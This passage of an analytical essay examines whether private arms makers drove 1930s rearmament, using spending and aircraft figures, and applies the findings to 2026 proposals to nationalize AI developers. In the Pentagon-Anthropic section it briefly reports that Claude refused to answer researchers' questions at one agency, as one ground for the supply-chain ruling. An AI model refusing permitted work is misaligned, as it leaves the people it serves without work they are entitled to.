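| Germany | 13.7 | 16.2 | 51 | Mostly private firms |
| Soviet Union | 8.4 | 4.7 | 38 | The state |
| Britain | 4.2 | 2.8 | 18 | State plants beside private firms |
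| Italy | 2.6 | 1.7 | 9 | Mostly private firms at first |
| France | 2.2 | 1.5 | 13 | State plants beside private firms; more state-owned from 1936 |
| United States | 0.6 | 1.7 | 12 | State plants beside private firms |

Calculated from Eloranta and Harrison

The Soviet Union, whose arms industry was state-owned, ranks third in speed of rearmament, when it should be near the bottom if state ownership slowed rearmament. It would rank second, behind Germany, if the comparison stopped in 1935, before Japan's full-scale war with China. Germany, where most arms firms were private, ranks near the top, and the United States, which had both state-owned and private plants, barely rearmed.

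Burden is an imperfect measure of how much a country armed, as the spending column shows. In 1938 France's burden was more than four times that of the United States, but the two countries spent about the same amount because the American economy was more than four times as large. Britain spent about half as much as Japan, although its burden was less than a third of Japan's.

### Aircraft output

Spending also covers pay, food and fuel, so counting weapons is a useful check. Harrison gives yearly output of combat aircraft, but only from September 1939. The table converts his rounded totals into monthly averages because they cover only part of some years.

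| Country | September–December 1939 | 1940 | 1941 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | – | – | 1,370 (second half) |
| Britain | 325 | 720 | 1,100 |
| Germany | 575 | 550 | 700 |
| Japan | 175 | 180 | 270 |
| Italy | – | – | 290 |
| United States | – | – | 1,400 (December) |

Combat aircraft built per month, calculated from Harrison

French factories built about 263 military aircraft of all types a month in 1939, and Soviet industry supplied about 880 aircraft a month in 1940. Neither number is strictly comparable with Harrison's, since both may include trainers and transports.

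Aircraft output shows no consistent link to ownership either. The Soviet state industry built more aircraft a month in late 1941 than Britain or Germany, even though the country had just been invaded. Britain's aircraft makers were private, with help from state-owned shadow factories, and their monthly output more than tripled between late 1939 and 1941. Germany's largest aircraft makers were partly state-owned, and output there grew by only about a fifth.

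The table has two other limits. By 1940 Britain was fighting for survival, so its output reflects how much its factories could make rather than how willing the government was to arm. The table also counts all aircraft equally. Harrison lists a British Hurricane fighter with one 1,435-horsepower engine and a Lancaster bomber with four 1,300-horsepower engines, so a country that switched to heavy bombers would seem to slow down while its factories did more work.

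### Why seven countries are too few

Of the seven countries, only the Soviet Union had a wholly state-owned arms industry. If ownership had no effect, the Soviet Union would still have had a one-in-seven chance of ranking last, so even a last-place ranking would have been weak evidence for the critics.

Adding Japan to the state-owned group strengthens the evidence a little. The group's two countries then rank first and third of seven. Only two of the 21 possible pairs of ranks are that high or higher, so chance would produce such a result about one time in ten, and the ranking is also poor evidence that state industries arm faster. The result also depends on which countries are classed as state-owned. Japan's aircraft makers were private. Maiolo writes in *What was the Relationship between Military Power and International Order in the 1920s and 1930s?* that Mussolini's government took ownership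 of heavy industry during the decade, and counting Italy as state-owned would add a country that armed slowly.

The type of government fits the ranking better than ownership. By 1938 none of the top three countries was a working democracy. Eloranta finds that the authoritarian states overtook the democracies in their share of military spending in 1933, mainly because of Germany. Italy is the exception, a dictatorship whose burden rose less than Britain's. Maiolo points out that Italy depended on coal and metals that came by sea, and that its wars in Africa and Spain used up resources it had meant for building up industry.

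No democratic great power had a wholly state-owned arms industry, so nobody can say how such a country would have behaved. France came closest, but only for its last three years of peace.

### Changes within each country

Comparing a country with its own past avoids some of these problems, because its geography and much else stay the same. The Soviet state owned every arms plant throughout the 1930s, yet the army's weapons purchases rose nearly sixfold from 1930 to 1933, fell by more than a quarter in 1935 and then almost tripled between 1937 and 1940. Eloranta's figures for the Soviet burden also swing widely, from 9.7 per cent in 1925 to 2.3 in 1930 and 10.7 in 1938, though he considers Soviet data perhaps the most suspect in his sample. Ownership can't explain these changes because it stayed the same.

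Maiolo also writes that Soviet leaders felt secure enough in 1937–38 to move resources from the military to consumers. This is harder to accept, because the army bought 71 per cent more weapons in 1938 than in 1937, according to Davies and Harrison's series. The leaders may have intended such a shift, but weapons deliveries did not fall.

Germany's military spending rose sharply while most of its arms firms stayed private. According to the *Populo* table, it rose from 1.9 billion reichsmarks in 1933 to 30 billion in 1939, while national product only a little more than doubled. Military spending therefore grew from 3 per cent of national product in 1933 to 13 per cent in 1936 and 23 per cent in 1939. German History in Documents and Images' *Armaments Expenditures 1928-1943* dates the sharp increase to Hitler's appointment as chancellor. German arms firms had also been mostly private before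 his appointment, when military spending was below 1 per cent of national product.

The pause of 1937 does not seem to have come from the firms either. Maiolo explains that Germany had to pay for its imports by exporting steel it needed for ships, tanks and aircraft, and that rearmament had reached a plateau by the end of that year.

In 1930 all seven burdens lay between 0.9 and 4.6 per cent, and by 1938 they ranged from 1.5 to 22.7 per cent. Except in France, and to a lesser extent Germany and Italy, the mix of state and private plants changed little between those dates, so ownership alone cannot explain why the burdens diverged.

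Private ownership of arms production could still have affected how strongly a country reacted to danger. If two countries faced the same threat, the one with private makers might raise its military burden by five points and the one with state plants by four. Attlee's moderate version of the theory predicts a difference like this. Swings of 8, 14 or 20 points would hide it unless one could first measure the threat and subtract its effect.

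### Eloranta's study of seventeen countries

Eloranta tried to measure threats and their effect on spending. His study covers the seven powers above and ten smaller European states (Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland) from 1920 to 1938. In 1929 these seventeen countries accounted for 87.7 per cent of the world's military spending.

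He treats military spending as an impure public good. A pure public good benefits everyone, including those who do not pay for it, and one person's benefit does not reduce another's. National defense comes close to this. Military spending is impure because it also brings private benefits to particular groups, such as officials who want a larger department or companies that want contracts. The critics of arms makers had the companies in mind.

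In simplified form, his equation for country *i* in year *t* is:

burden(*i*, *t*) = constant + system + alliances + country + controls + error

- "System" stands for conditions that all countries faced, such as total military spending, the authoritarian states' spending and how concentrated power was. Eloranta enters these with a delay of one or two years, because budgets take time to change.
- "Alliances" covers membership of particular alliances.
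- "Country" covers income, the price of weapons, the threat from Germany, the country's own spending the year before and its domestic politics.
- "Controls" are population and a score for how democratic the country was.

Eloranta estimated the equations for all the countries together, using seemingly unrelated regressions. This method allows for shocks, such as the Depression, that affect many countries in the same year. It also assumes that most of the variables have the same effect in every country. That is a strong assumption, and Eloranta warns against relying too much on the estimates because of it. He repeated the analysis with the military's share of government spending in place of the burden, and again with only the eleven European states whose data he trusted more.

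The clearest result is that countries spent more on their militaries after the authoritarian states had spent more. The estimate is positive in all twelve reported versions. In the preferred version for the military burden, a 10 per cent rise in the authoritarian states' spending was associated with a burden about 2 per cent higher a year later, so a burden of 5 per cent would become 5.1 per cent. The threat from Germany specifically had no measurable effect on the seventeen countries' burdens, but it was associated with a larger military share of their budgets.

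Alliances had little effect on military spending. Eloranta looked for free riding, in which a small country spends less because a strong ally will protect it, and found none among the seventeen countries. He found a limited amount among the eleven European states. He attributes this to spillovers from the other European states, as if they formed a loose alliance. He concludes that the League of Nations did not work as an alliance.

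Domestic politics also had modest effects. Spending was slightly lower where a prime minister depended more on parliament to stay in office, and elections made no difference. The division of parliament among parties, which Eloranta measured as 1 minus the sum of the squares of their shares of seats, had almost no effect. Eloranta writes in his summary that democracies tended to spend less, but the democracy score has an effect close to zero in his preferred models of the burden, which allow for the other factors.

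A country's own spending the year before was a much better predictor of its military burden. In the preferred version, a country that spent 10 per cent more in one year tended to have a burden nearly 5 per cent higher the next. Eloranta suggests that officials may have been defending their budgets. Lobbying by arms makers would produce the same pattern, and so would paying for a warship over three years.

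Some of the estimates are fragile. Up to twelve of the variables describe the world as a whole or its two leading economies, so they have nearly the same value for every country in a given year. The study has only seventeen usable years, and many of these variables rose together in the 1930s, which makes it hard to separate their effects. For instance, the estimated effect of total military spending on countries' burdens is positive in the sample of seventeen countries but strongly negative in the sample of eleven. The smaller sample has better data, but it leaves out five of the seven great powers, including Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union.

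None of the variables in Eloranta's model records who owned the arms plants. Some versions of the model include a separate constant for each country, which absorbs anything about the country that stayed the same. In most of the seventeen countries, that would include ownership. Eloranta also says that he could not examine groups within each country in depth. His study supports the view that countries armed in response to others, but it doesn't test whether private makers strengthened the response.

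Economic growth may also raise military spending. A study by RAND, an American research organization, found that it tended to do so in Germany, France, Russia, Japan and the United States from 1870 to 1939. In Eloranta's preferred estimate, however, a country whose income was 10 per cent higher spent a share of that income on the military that was about 10 per cent lower, so it spent roughly the same amount. The 1930s may have been unusual because the richest power, the United States, felt the least threatened.

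### An arms race that no country controlled

Maiolo's essay, published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, also attributes arming to what other countries did, but it uses records of decisions rather than statistics. He defines an arms race as a system of intense military competition that no single participant controls. He thinks the great powers fell into one in 1936. By then, according to League of Nations figures, world military spending had tripled in three years.

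In his account, governments had learned from the First World War that the next war would depend on whole economies, so "armament" came to include factories, food and raw materials as well as weapons. The arms race therefore pushed every government toward control of its economy. Germany, Italy, Japan and the Soviet Union accepted this in peacetime, but Britain and France resisted it because their leaders believed that a permanent war economy would destroy the liberal society they wanted to defend. They tried to arm just enough to convince Hitler and Mussolini that Germany and Italy could not win a short war.

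Maiolo argues that the timing of rearmament then added to the pressure for war. Germany had armed early and reached the limits of its economy while its rivals were speeding up. By the summer of 1939 Hitler knew he was losing the arms race, which made him readier to risk war over Poland. Rising output of aircraft and tanks made Britain and France more willing to fight.

Ownership does not separate the two groups of countries. Germany, where industry was mostly private, and the Soviet Union, where the state owned the factories, were both in the total mobilization group. The more cautious group included France, which had just bought most of its airframe makers. The lobbying Maiolo mentions came from military advisers, who in every country urged political leaders to reorganize the economy for war.

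Maiolo's account explains the years after 1936 better than it explains how the arms race began. The Soviet buildup started in the late 1920s, when no rival was arming quickly, and Hitler wanted an empire in the east whatever his neighbors did. Maiolo himself attributes much of the start to the Depression, which brought Hitler to power and ended the gold standard, a system of fixed exchange rates that had made heavy military spending difficult.

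If the seven countries armed in response to each other, the comparison between them is weaker still, because they are closer to one case than to seven independent ones. British spending in 1938, for example, was partly a result of German spending.

### Which versions of the theory remain

The figures are strong evidence against the strong version of the claim that private profit drives arms races. The share of national income that the Soviet Union spent on arms more than doubled between 1930 and 1935, although the country had no private arms makers. The Soviet buildup was already under way in 1930, when Germany was spending less than 1 per cent of its national income on arms.

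The figures don't refute Attlee's moderate version of the claim, mainly because they are too coarse to test it. If private profit had added a full percentage point to Britain's burden of 6.5 per cent in 1938, neither the tables nor Eloranta's study would show it. Profit is unlikely to have been the main cause of the largest changes, because Germany's burden grew sixteenfold with mostly private firms at both the start and end of the period. Fortune's opposite warning, that a state industry would arm more heavily than a private one, is just as hard to confirm. The Soviet Union did arm heavily, but Germany spent a larger share of its income.

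The figures don't test the export version of the claim, because military burden measures what a government spends on its own forces and leaves out what its factories sell abroad.

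## Why did state ownership not remove the pressure to arm?

State ownership removed the shareholders who gained from arms orders, but other pressures to arm remained. Governments still decided how much to buy, and they still feared each other's weapons. Officers, officials and managers still benefited more from a large program than a small one. These pressures existed whoever owned the factories, which helps explain why the figures for the 1930s show no clear link between ownership and the speed of arming.

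### Governments did the buying

A factory can sell battleships only to governments, its own or foreign ones. Noel-Baker used this fact to argue that arms-making was in effect a public service. The same fact also limits what nationalization can achieve, because a government that buys most of a factory's weapons can already cut production by ordering fewer.

Even Zaharoff expected his customers to want arms before he approached them. In October 1918 he advised Vickers on the countries that would emerge in Eastern Europe after the war. "The first thing these new states will do will be to arm," he wrote, in a passage quoted in the historian Grant's *Between Depression and Disarmament*. He proposed sending representatives and bankers to offer each country its first public loan, from which it would pay Vickers. The loan would let a poor country buy weapons it could not otherwise afford, so a private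 seller could affect how much a government bought even if the government had decided on its own to arm.

When the League of Nations tried to regulate arms sales, small states that bought arms saw the controls as a threat to their sovereignty and security. According to Grant, delegates from Greece, Turkey and Romania worked to keep any agreement from limiting their purchases.

### The security dilemma

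Governments that want only to be safe can still end up in an arms race, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma. When one country arms to feel safer, its neighbor feels less safe and arms too, so neither gets the safety it wanted.

Suppose countries A and B each have 100 military aircraft and own all their aircraft factories. Neither means to attack. But neither can be sure what the other intends or how good its aircraft are, so each wants 10 per cent more aircraft than the other has.

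| Step | Country A | Country B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| A builds | 110 | 100 | 210 |
| B responds | 110 | 121 | 231 |
| A responds | 133 | 121 | 254 |
| B responds | 133 | 146 | 279 |

If two countries, A and B, each start with 100 aircraft and take turns building enough for a 10 per cent lead, they have 279 between them after four steps. B is then ahead, and A will try to overturn its lead next, though no private owner has made a profit. If private arms makers frighten both governments into wanting a 15 per cent lead instead, the total after four steps is 327. Attlee's moderate version of the theory describes this second case, in which profit speeds up a race that would have happened anyway. But an ambitious air marshal could also persuade a government to seek the larger lead.

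A treaty that limited two countries to 100 aircraft each would stop the race between them whether their factories were state-owned or private, as long as each country could check the other's numbers. The British Royal Commission also considered arms limitation more important than any change to the industry.

Sir Edward Grey, the British Foreign Secretary in 1914, blamed the First World War on the growth of armaments and the fear it caused, writing that "it was these that made war inevitable". Grey had taken part in the decisions of 1914, so he had some reason to prefer a cause that no single minister controlled. By the mid-1930s many politicians agreed with him. According to Grant, this belief that arms cause wars made the public more anxious and readier to look for culprits, whom they found in the private arms makers.

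The security dilemma explains Soviet and Japanese arming in the 1930s fairly well, since each country cited the other's strength as a reason to arm. It explains the German case poorly because Hitler wanted to conquer territory. Germany's neighbors were right to be afraid, and their rearmament did not result from a misunderstanding.

### Officers, ministries and managers

In 1961 President Dwight Eisenhower warned Americans about the "military-industrial complex". Scholars adopted the phrase for a coalition of soldiers and arms makers that presses for military spending. Their theory descends from the one of the 1930s but blames more people. *Testing the Theory of the Military-Industrial Complex* (1973), edited by Steven Rosen, lists professional soldiers and the managers of arms industries among the groups with a stake in high spending, and adds owners only for capitalist countries. Nationalization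 would therefore leave soldiers and managers with the same interest in high spending. A larger army has more senior posts, a larger ministry has more money to distribute, and the manager of a growing factory has a safer job.

Officials who compete for money do not necessarily raise the total, however. Harrison shows why with a simple model in his study of Soviet industry and the Red Army. Suppose *n* groups, each with the same chance of winning, compete for a project that will bring the winner a surplus of *k*. Each expects to gain *k*/*n* on average, so each is willing to spend up to that much on lobbying. Five design offices competing for a surplus of 10 million rubles will each spend up to 2 million, and together they can use up the whole 10 million. The lobbying decides who gets the project, and if the offices pay for it out of the defense budget, the country may even end up with fewer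 weapons.

Harrison argues that lobbying can increase military spending only if military projects can exceed their budgets without much penalty and, in a planned economy, have priority when the state rations materials. Soviet arms projects met both conditions to some degree. In the democracies of the 1920s, parliaments kept military budgets low and arms makers could do little about it. A lobby inside a state-owned industry could therefore have had more effect than a private one.

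Under Stalin, though, the army and the arms industry do not seem to have lobbied together, because each gained more by cheating the other. Stalin also moved officials around to stop them from forming personal ties. After his death in 1953, senior officials stayed in their posts longer and had more chance to build trust. Dmitry Ustinov held ministerial posts for more than forty years, first in the armament industry and eventually as defense minister. Harrison thinks a lasting alliance between the army and industry was more likely then. The state owned the factories throughout, so the change came from how Soviet leaders managed their officials.

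State ownership did not prevent monopoly either. In 1946 the new head of the Soviet air force, Konstantin Vershinin, complained to Stalin that aircraft designers had too much control over the air force's plans for experimental aircraft. Only three offices designed fighters, and every other type had a single design office. Harrison notes that this arrangement gave the designers and the previous air force leaders a quiet life but left the air force with backward aircraft.

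Officers can also compete with each other, as Japan's army and navy did, and neither service needed a private shareholder to want more money.

### Secrecy

Military budgets are easy to inflate for reasons that have little to do with who owns the arms factories. Governments choose weapons in secret and often never explain their choices. They buy weapons as insurance against a worst case whose probability nobody can calculate. The people who propose a new weapon usually know better than the minister whether it will work. Harrison argues that these conditions invite lobbying under any system of government.

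Private firms kept secrets too, but legislators could uncover some of them. The engine maker Gnôme et Rhône reported a net profit of 14.3 million francs for 1916, but a French parliamentary inquiry calculated that it had made 33.6 million. Legislators in Britain and the United States also saw some arms makers' files. No Soviet legislator or newspaper could investigate a state factory in this way. Harrison says in his lecture notes that Soviet leaders spent some resources on defense without counting them, which goes further than publishing false totals.

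Private ownership also gave the public a target for its anger. Eloranta and Wilson report that in 1938, 90 per cent of the British public wanted tighter legal control of arms makers' profits. If the state had owned all the plants, that pressure on ministers and firms might have stopped while arms spending continued.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union spent a larger share of its income on defense than the United States did. Most of the difference could come from Soviet leaders' wish to keep up with a richer rival, so it may not be a good measure of the effect of secrecy. Estimates for the 1960s to the 1980s put the Soviet share at between 10 and 16 per cent, while the American share fell from 9 per cent in 1960 to less than 6 per cent in 1980. The American economy was always at least twice as large, and a country must spend 16 per cent of its income to match a rival that has twice the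 income and spends 8 per cent of it.

### Plants that needed orders

Fortune had predicted that a state would keep making weapons because it had to keep its arms plants busy. Private makers did face this pressure. War material made up 54 per cent of the output of Krupp, the largest arms firm in the world, in the last financial year before the First World War, and between 70 and 90 per cent during the war. A firm that depends so heavily on weapons loses most of its business when governments stop buying. Grant thinks critics were broadly right that arms makers wanted to keep their factories working, although they got many of the details wrong.

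State plants also have machines and workers to keep busy, and they can win political support. Eloranta and Wilson note that the United States Navy's own aircraft factory had considerable support in Congress in the 1920s, though private makers still kept it from growing. Yet there is little evidence that idle state plants pushed up military spending between the wars, and less than for the other pressures that remain after nationalization. The Japanese army cut its arsenals' workforce by about two thirds, Woolwich built locomotives, and Soviet arms factories made civilian goods.

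### Does business want war?

In *Capitalism at War*, Harrison (2012) asks whether business has favored war more than the elites of other systems have. He accepts much of what the critics said about firms' methods. Firms routinely lobby politicians and give them money, and investors value political connections. But he finds few examples of firms that pressed for conflict with another country. In his view, governments usually lead, and firms take the opportunities governments offer.

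One of his tests uses share prices, which reflect the profits investors expect. He looked at the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, for ten working days before and after the outbreak of eight twentieth-century wars and crises. The index rose in only two cases, and the median change was a fall of 5.2 per cent. In 1914 the New York exchange closed for more than four months.

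The result shows that American investors as a whole did not welcome war. It is much weaker evidence about arms makers, because the index covers many kinds of companies and a gun maker's shares can rise while the average falls. The test also uses the wrong period for the profit-motive theory. An arms maker could profit most from years of tension and rising orders without any war, and the four delegations at Geneva thought the makers wanted strained relations. Share prices during the years of rearmament would be a better test.

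Harrison also questions whether firms profited as much from war as people believed. Research that corrected profits for inflation and used a wider sample of firms found that German profits and wages fell together in the First World War. Historians had previously thought that big firms gained at the workers' expense. The share of income going to the very rich fell sharply in every country at war with available figures. In neutral Argentina, the richest 1 per cent raised their share from a fifth to more than a quarter between 1940 and 1943. Harrison remarks that nobody blames Argentine beef producers for the Second World War. Neutral sellers are still the interesting case for the export version of the theory, though, since they can profit from a war without paying for it.

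His other evidence is about particular businessmen and firms. Hugo Stinnes, a German mining and shipping magnate, warned the Kaiser against war before 1914, supported conquest once the war began, and returned to favoring free trade afterwards. Gustav Krupp warned President Hindenburg against Hitler, then backed Hitler when he took power, mainly to keep the firm in his family. Industrialists paid for Hitler's election campaign of March 1933, but Hitler chose whom to invite to the fundraising meeting and opened it with a threat. In Japan, Mitsubishi repeatedly put off expanding its civilian motor business because the army wanted war production. Kawasaki was more willing to build before it had military orders, and the government later took over the risk by supplying capital.

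Harrison reads these cases as support for Mason's primacy of politics, and he describes business's interest in war as "opportunity, not strategy". His later lecture notes are a little less favorable to the firms. Asked whether they lobby for confrontation, he answers "yes, conditionally", meaning that they do if politicians present the chance and it looks profitable. Attlee could have accepted that answer, since he held only that arms makers made matters worse.

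Most of the businessmen Harrison discusses also lived under dictators or generals, where firms had the least power to lead. His main democratic case is the United States during the Cold War, where he accepts much of the critics' argument. In Robert Higgs's account, arms firms gave donations to politicians and jobs to voters, and politicians gave the firms contracts. This made the military budget larger than the country needed, and part of it went on equipment the armed forces did not want. Voters could still stop the growth when taxes or casualties became too high. Higgs found that the balance of public opinion on military spending was the most important factor in whether it rose or fell. For the interwar years, Eloranta and Wilson add that many American business leaders thought peace was better for profits.

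### Rulers who needed no lobby

If firms seldom lead, nationalizing them should not change much. In his lecture notes, Harrison uses the Soviet case to answer whether public ownership can avoid a military lobby. The state owned the arms plants, but nobody needed to lobby the country's rulers for more military spending, because they already wanted it. He draws on Vladimir Kontorovich and Alexander Wein, who tried to infer the rulers' aims from their spending. Military spending was high, consumption was low, and most investment went to heavy industry. Kontorovich and Wein concluded that the rulers were pursuing military power more than socialism or economic growth. However, leaders who wanted rapid industrialization and feared an attack could have spent money the same way, so the pattern does not settle what the rulers wanted most.

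In 1980 David Holloway, a scholar of Soviet military policy, gave the best-known version of the idea that the Soviet state was itself a military-industrial complex, rather than a country that had one. He called the idea too sweeping, but thought it useful for showing that military power had shaped the whole history of the Soviet state, so that it seemed wrong to picture a separate lobby at work inside it. Mikhail Agursky and Hannes Adomeit had discussed a similar saying in 1978. They saw some truth in it, because the Soviet system shut out independent civilian groups that could have resisted military demands, but thought it too broad to mean much if taken literally.

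Holloway was right to be cautious about describing the whole Soviet state as a lobby. If the whole state is the lobby, the word no longer explains anything, because there is nobody left to influence. The description also obscures the quarrels between the army and the factories over prices and quality. It doesn't explain when military spending rose or fell either, though spending changed enormously between 1925 and 1940.

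Russia's longer history also suggests that ownership made little difference. Harrison notes that in 1913, when Russia still had private arms makers, it spent about 5 per cent of its national income on defense. In 1937 the Soviet Union spent about 6 per cent.

### What defenders of the theory can still say

A defender of the profit-motive theory can accept all of this and still argue that state industries were reacting to races that private firms had begun. Soviet leaders feared countries that Vickers, Krupp and Schneider had helped to arm. Grant shows that these firms depended heavily on selling to rivals. Between 1860 and 1914 their most important market was Eastern Europe, where Russia, the Ottoman Empire and the Balkan states all bought from them. Governments later did little to restrain them. Between 1931 and 1937 Britain granted an average of more than 400 licenses a year for arms exports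 and refused 27 in total, or about one in a hundred. Firms may not have applied when they expected a refusal, but the system does not appear to have been strict.

Private profit explains the spread of weapons better than it explains the start of arms races. By Grant's figures, French state arsenals employed 38,000 workers on the eve of the First World War and private arms factories employed 12,500, so about three quarters of France's arms workers were employed by the state while the country was in an arms race with Germany. In the late 1920s, when Soviet leaders decided to build up their arms industry, Western makers were short of orders. The most dramatic allegation, that Schneider used its control of Skoda to help finance Hitler, has not held up either.

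A defender of the claim has a stronger case in arguing that profit raised prices, exports and particular programs without setting the overall level of armament, as with the Finnish warships and the expansion of IG Farben and Degussa. Higgs and a colleague found that big American arms contractors earned far more for their shareholders between 1970 and 1989 than the risks could explain, although Harrison warns that the statistics would probably not meet modern standards. Soviet factories also overcharged the army, so high prices are not unique to private owners. Still, nothing in the record of the 1930s refutes this more limited claim, and the Finnish case directly supports it.

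State ownership might make restraint easier for a government that wants it. Such a government can close a production line without fighting shareholders and refuse a foreign order without depriving a private firm of profit. Japan's army shrank its arsenals in the 1920s, but Sweden cut its forces in the same decade with mostly private makers, so restraint did not require state ownership. No great power in the 1930s took over its arms plants and then tried to arm less, and France armed faster after taking over many of its plants.

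From 1919 to 1929 the United States, Britain, France and Italy embargoed arms sales to China, hoping to end the fighting between its warlords. Czechoslovakia did not join, and its private firms profited, as the critics would have expected. But French and Italian officials also broke the embargo to win a share of the trade, and taking over the private arms makers would not have stopped them.

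## What does the record suggest about nationalizing AI developers?

Nationalizing AI developers could end a race between companies within one country, but the record of the 1930s suggests that it would not by itself end a race between countries. These developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude). In 2026 several writers asked the United States government to take some of them over, with arguments much like those against Vickers and Krupp. But AI developers sell mainly to businesses and the public, so profit may drive their race more than it drove the arms races of the 1930s.

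### Proposals for public ownership

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (August 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that both companies began with promises to serve the public and then gave in to market incentives. They propose turning the companies into government agencies. National laboratories under congressional oversight would develop the models, and public bodies would run the data centers much as they run water or power utilities. Without investors to impress, the laboratories could limit training runs according to their cost and public benefit. They could also drop the goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can.

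The plan applies only if investors decide that the companies cannot make money, which had not happened by the end of November. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record, which raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. The plan also covers only two companies, so the public laboratories would still have domestic rivals if Google and Elon Musk's xAI stayed privately owned.

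Others argue from AI's danger instead of market failure. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control, which is close to the language of *Merchants of Death*. Kim, in *AI’s power boom needs a public safeguard*, looks to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company. The Authority grew out of a dam and factories that the government began building during the First World War to make an ingredient for explosives. Congress refused to sell the factories to Henry Ford and later put the site to public use. The arms investment became a civilian service only after the end of the war had removed the need for the explosives.

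Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told users of X that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current course and that he wanted a close partnership between governments and companies.

In June, President Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). The next month, Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) reported that Altman had suggested giving public funds 5 per cent of each leading company. By December, Trump was considering a stake in the chip maker Nvidia, although his Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, objected, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia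 As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026).

Government purchases of shares in AI developers would work against what Schneier and Sanders want. A government that owns 5 per cent of a company gains when the company sells more, so it acquires the profit motive that public ownership was supposed to remove.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The strongest push for state control in 2026 came from the Defense Department, which sought control over the use of models more than ownership of them. The department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The department threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept government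 contracts for critical goods.

In the end the government punished Anthropic by refusing to buy from it. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a California judge found the label to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), but on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel label under a different law by two votes to one.

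The appeals court judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk was reasonable, and they thought the law did not require him to show bad intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). They found it enough that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, and the label was still in force in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

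The critics of the 1930s expected private makers to push for more arms and the state to hold them back. In the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the private company tried to limit military use of its AI and the government wanted the limits removed. If the state had owned Anthropic, Hegseth could have ordered the change. Competition also weakened Anthropic's position, because by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed with xAI, Google and six other companies to use their AI in its classified systems. State ownership of all the developers would have prevented this competition, but it would also have left no independent company to refuse.

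The government has also held models back. The Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Officials believed users could get around Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic thought the problem too limited to justify broad restrictions. The controls restricted who could use the finished models but did not slow development of the next one. Britain likewise licensed arms exports while it rearmed in the 1930s.

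### Control in small steps

Many analysts expect the United States to gain control of AI developers gradually, without buying them, a process they call soft nationalization. They argue that officials can meet most of their aims with reporting rules, contracts, licenses and board seats. A full takeover would bring lawsuits, huge compensation claims and the risk of losing the people who make the models. Some of the research teams are also embedded in much larger businesses, as Google's is.

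The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* divides nationalization into stages. The government first gets information, then gains a say over training and releases, and then draws the companies into classified work. It would consider seizure only if these steps failed or a crisis came. Information-gathering began in 2023, when President Biden used the Defense Production Act to make developers share safety-test results. A Trump order of June 2026 rejected licensing but set up a voluntary arrangement for officials to see new models 30 days early.

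Soft nationalization would produce a state-directed private industry like Germany's or Japan's in the 1930s. Those two countries raised their military burdens the most between 1930 and 1938, so this form of control can serve a government that wants to go fast. It could also serve one that wants to slow down, because officials who can give a company priority in chips and electricity or license its training runs can also withhold those resources or refuse the license.

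China has less need to formally seize private AI companies because its government already has more ways to direct them, including state purchases, rules on registering models, the allocation of computing power and party channels. The Cairo Review calls this "state steering" and argues that a takeover could drive away the engineers and entrepreneurs on whom China's progress depends. It finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are as deeply involved with the military as American ones.

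The Cairo Review lists several events that could make Beijing go further, including an American company crossing a dangerous capability threshold while China still depended on private firms. A Chinese breakthrough could have the same effect in Washington. In either case, the race between states would lead to nationalization, much as Britain's decision to rearm led it to build state-owned shadow factories.

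### A race between companies and a race between states

Common ownership could end the race between American AI companies if it covered all the leading ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Each therefore has reason to fear that it will lose the lead if it delays. A single owner could have the teams work together and spend longer on safety tests without losing customers to a domestic rival. But it could also keep them competing, as the Soviet state did with its weapons design offices.

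American companies are also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, by Amodei's estimate. That lead limits how much time a purely American slowdown could gain. If the lead is *L* months and American developers work at a fraction *s* of the Chinese pace, Chinese developers catch up after *L*/(1 − *s*) months.

| American pace, as a share of the Chinese pace | Months until China catches up, from a 6-month lead | Months until China catches up, from a 12-month lead |
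|---|---|---|
| Three quarters | 24 | 48 |
| Half | 12 | 24 |
| Complete stop | 6 | 12 |

The calculation assumes that Chinese developers keep a steady pace. If they rely on copying American models, they would slow down too, and the lead would last longer. But working at half speed would use up even a one-year lead in two years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making advanced AI safe will take many years of slower progress, and so will probably require an agreement with China.

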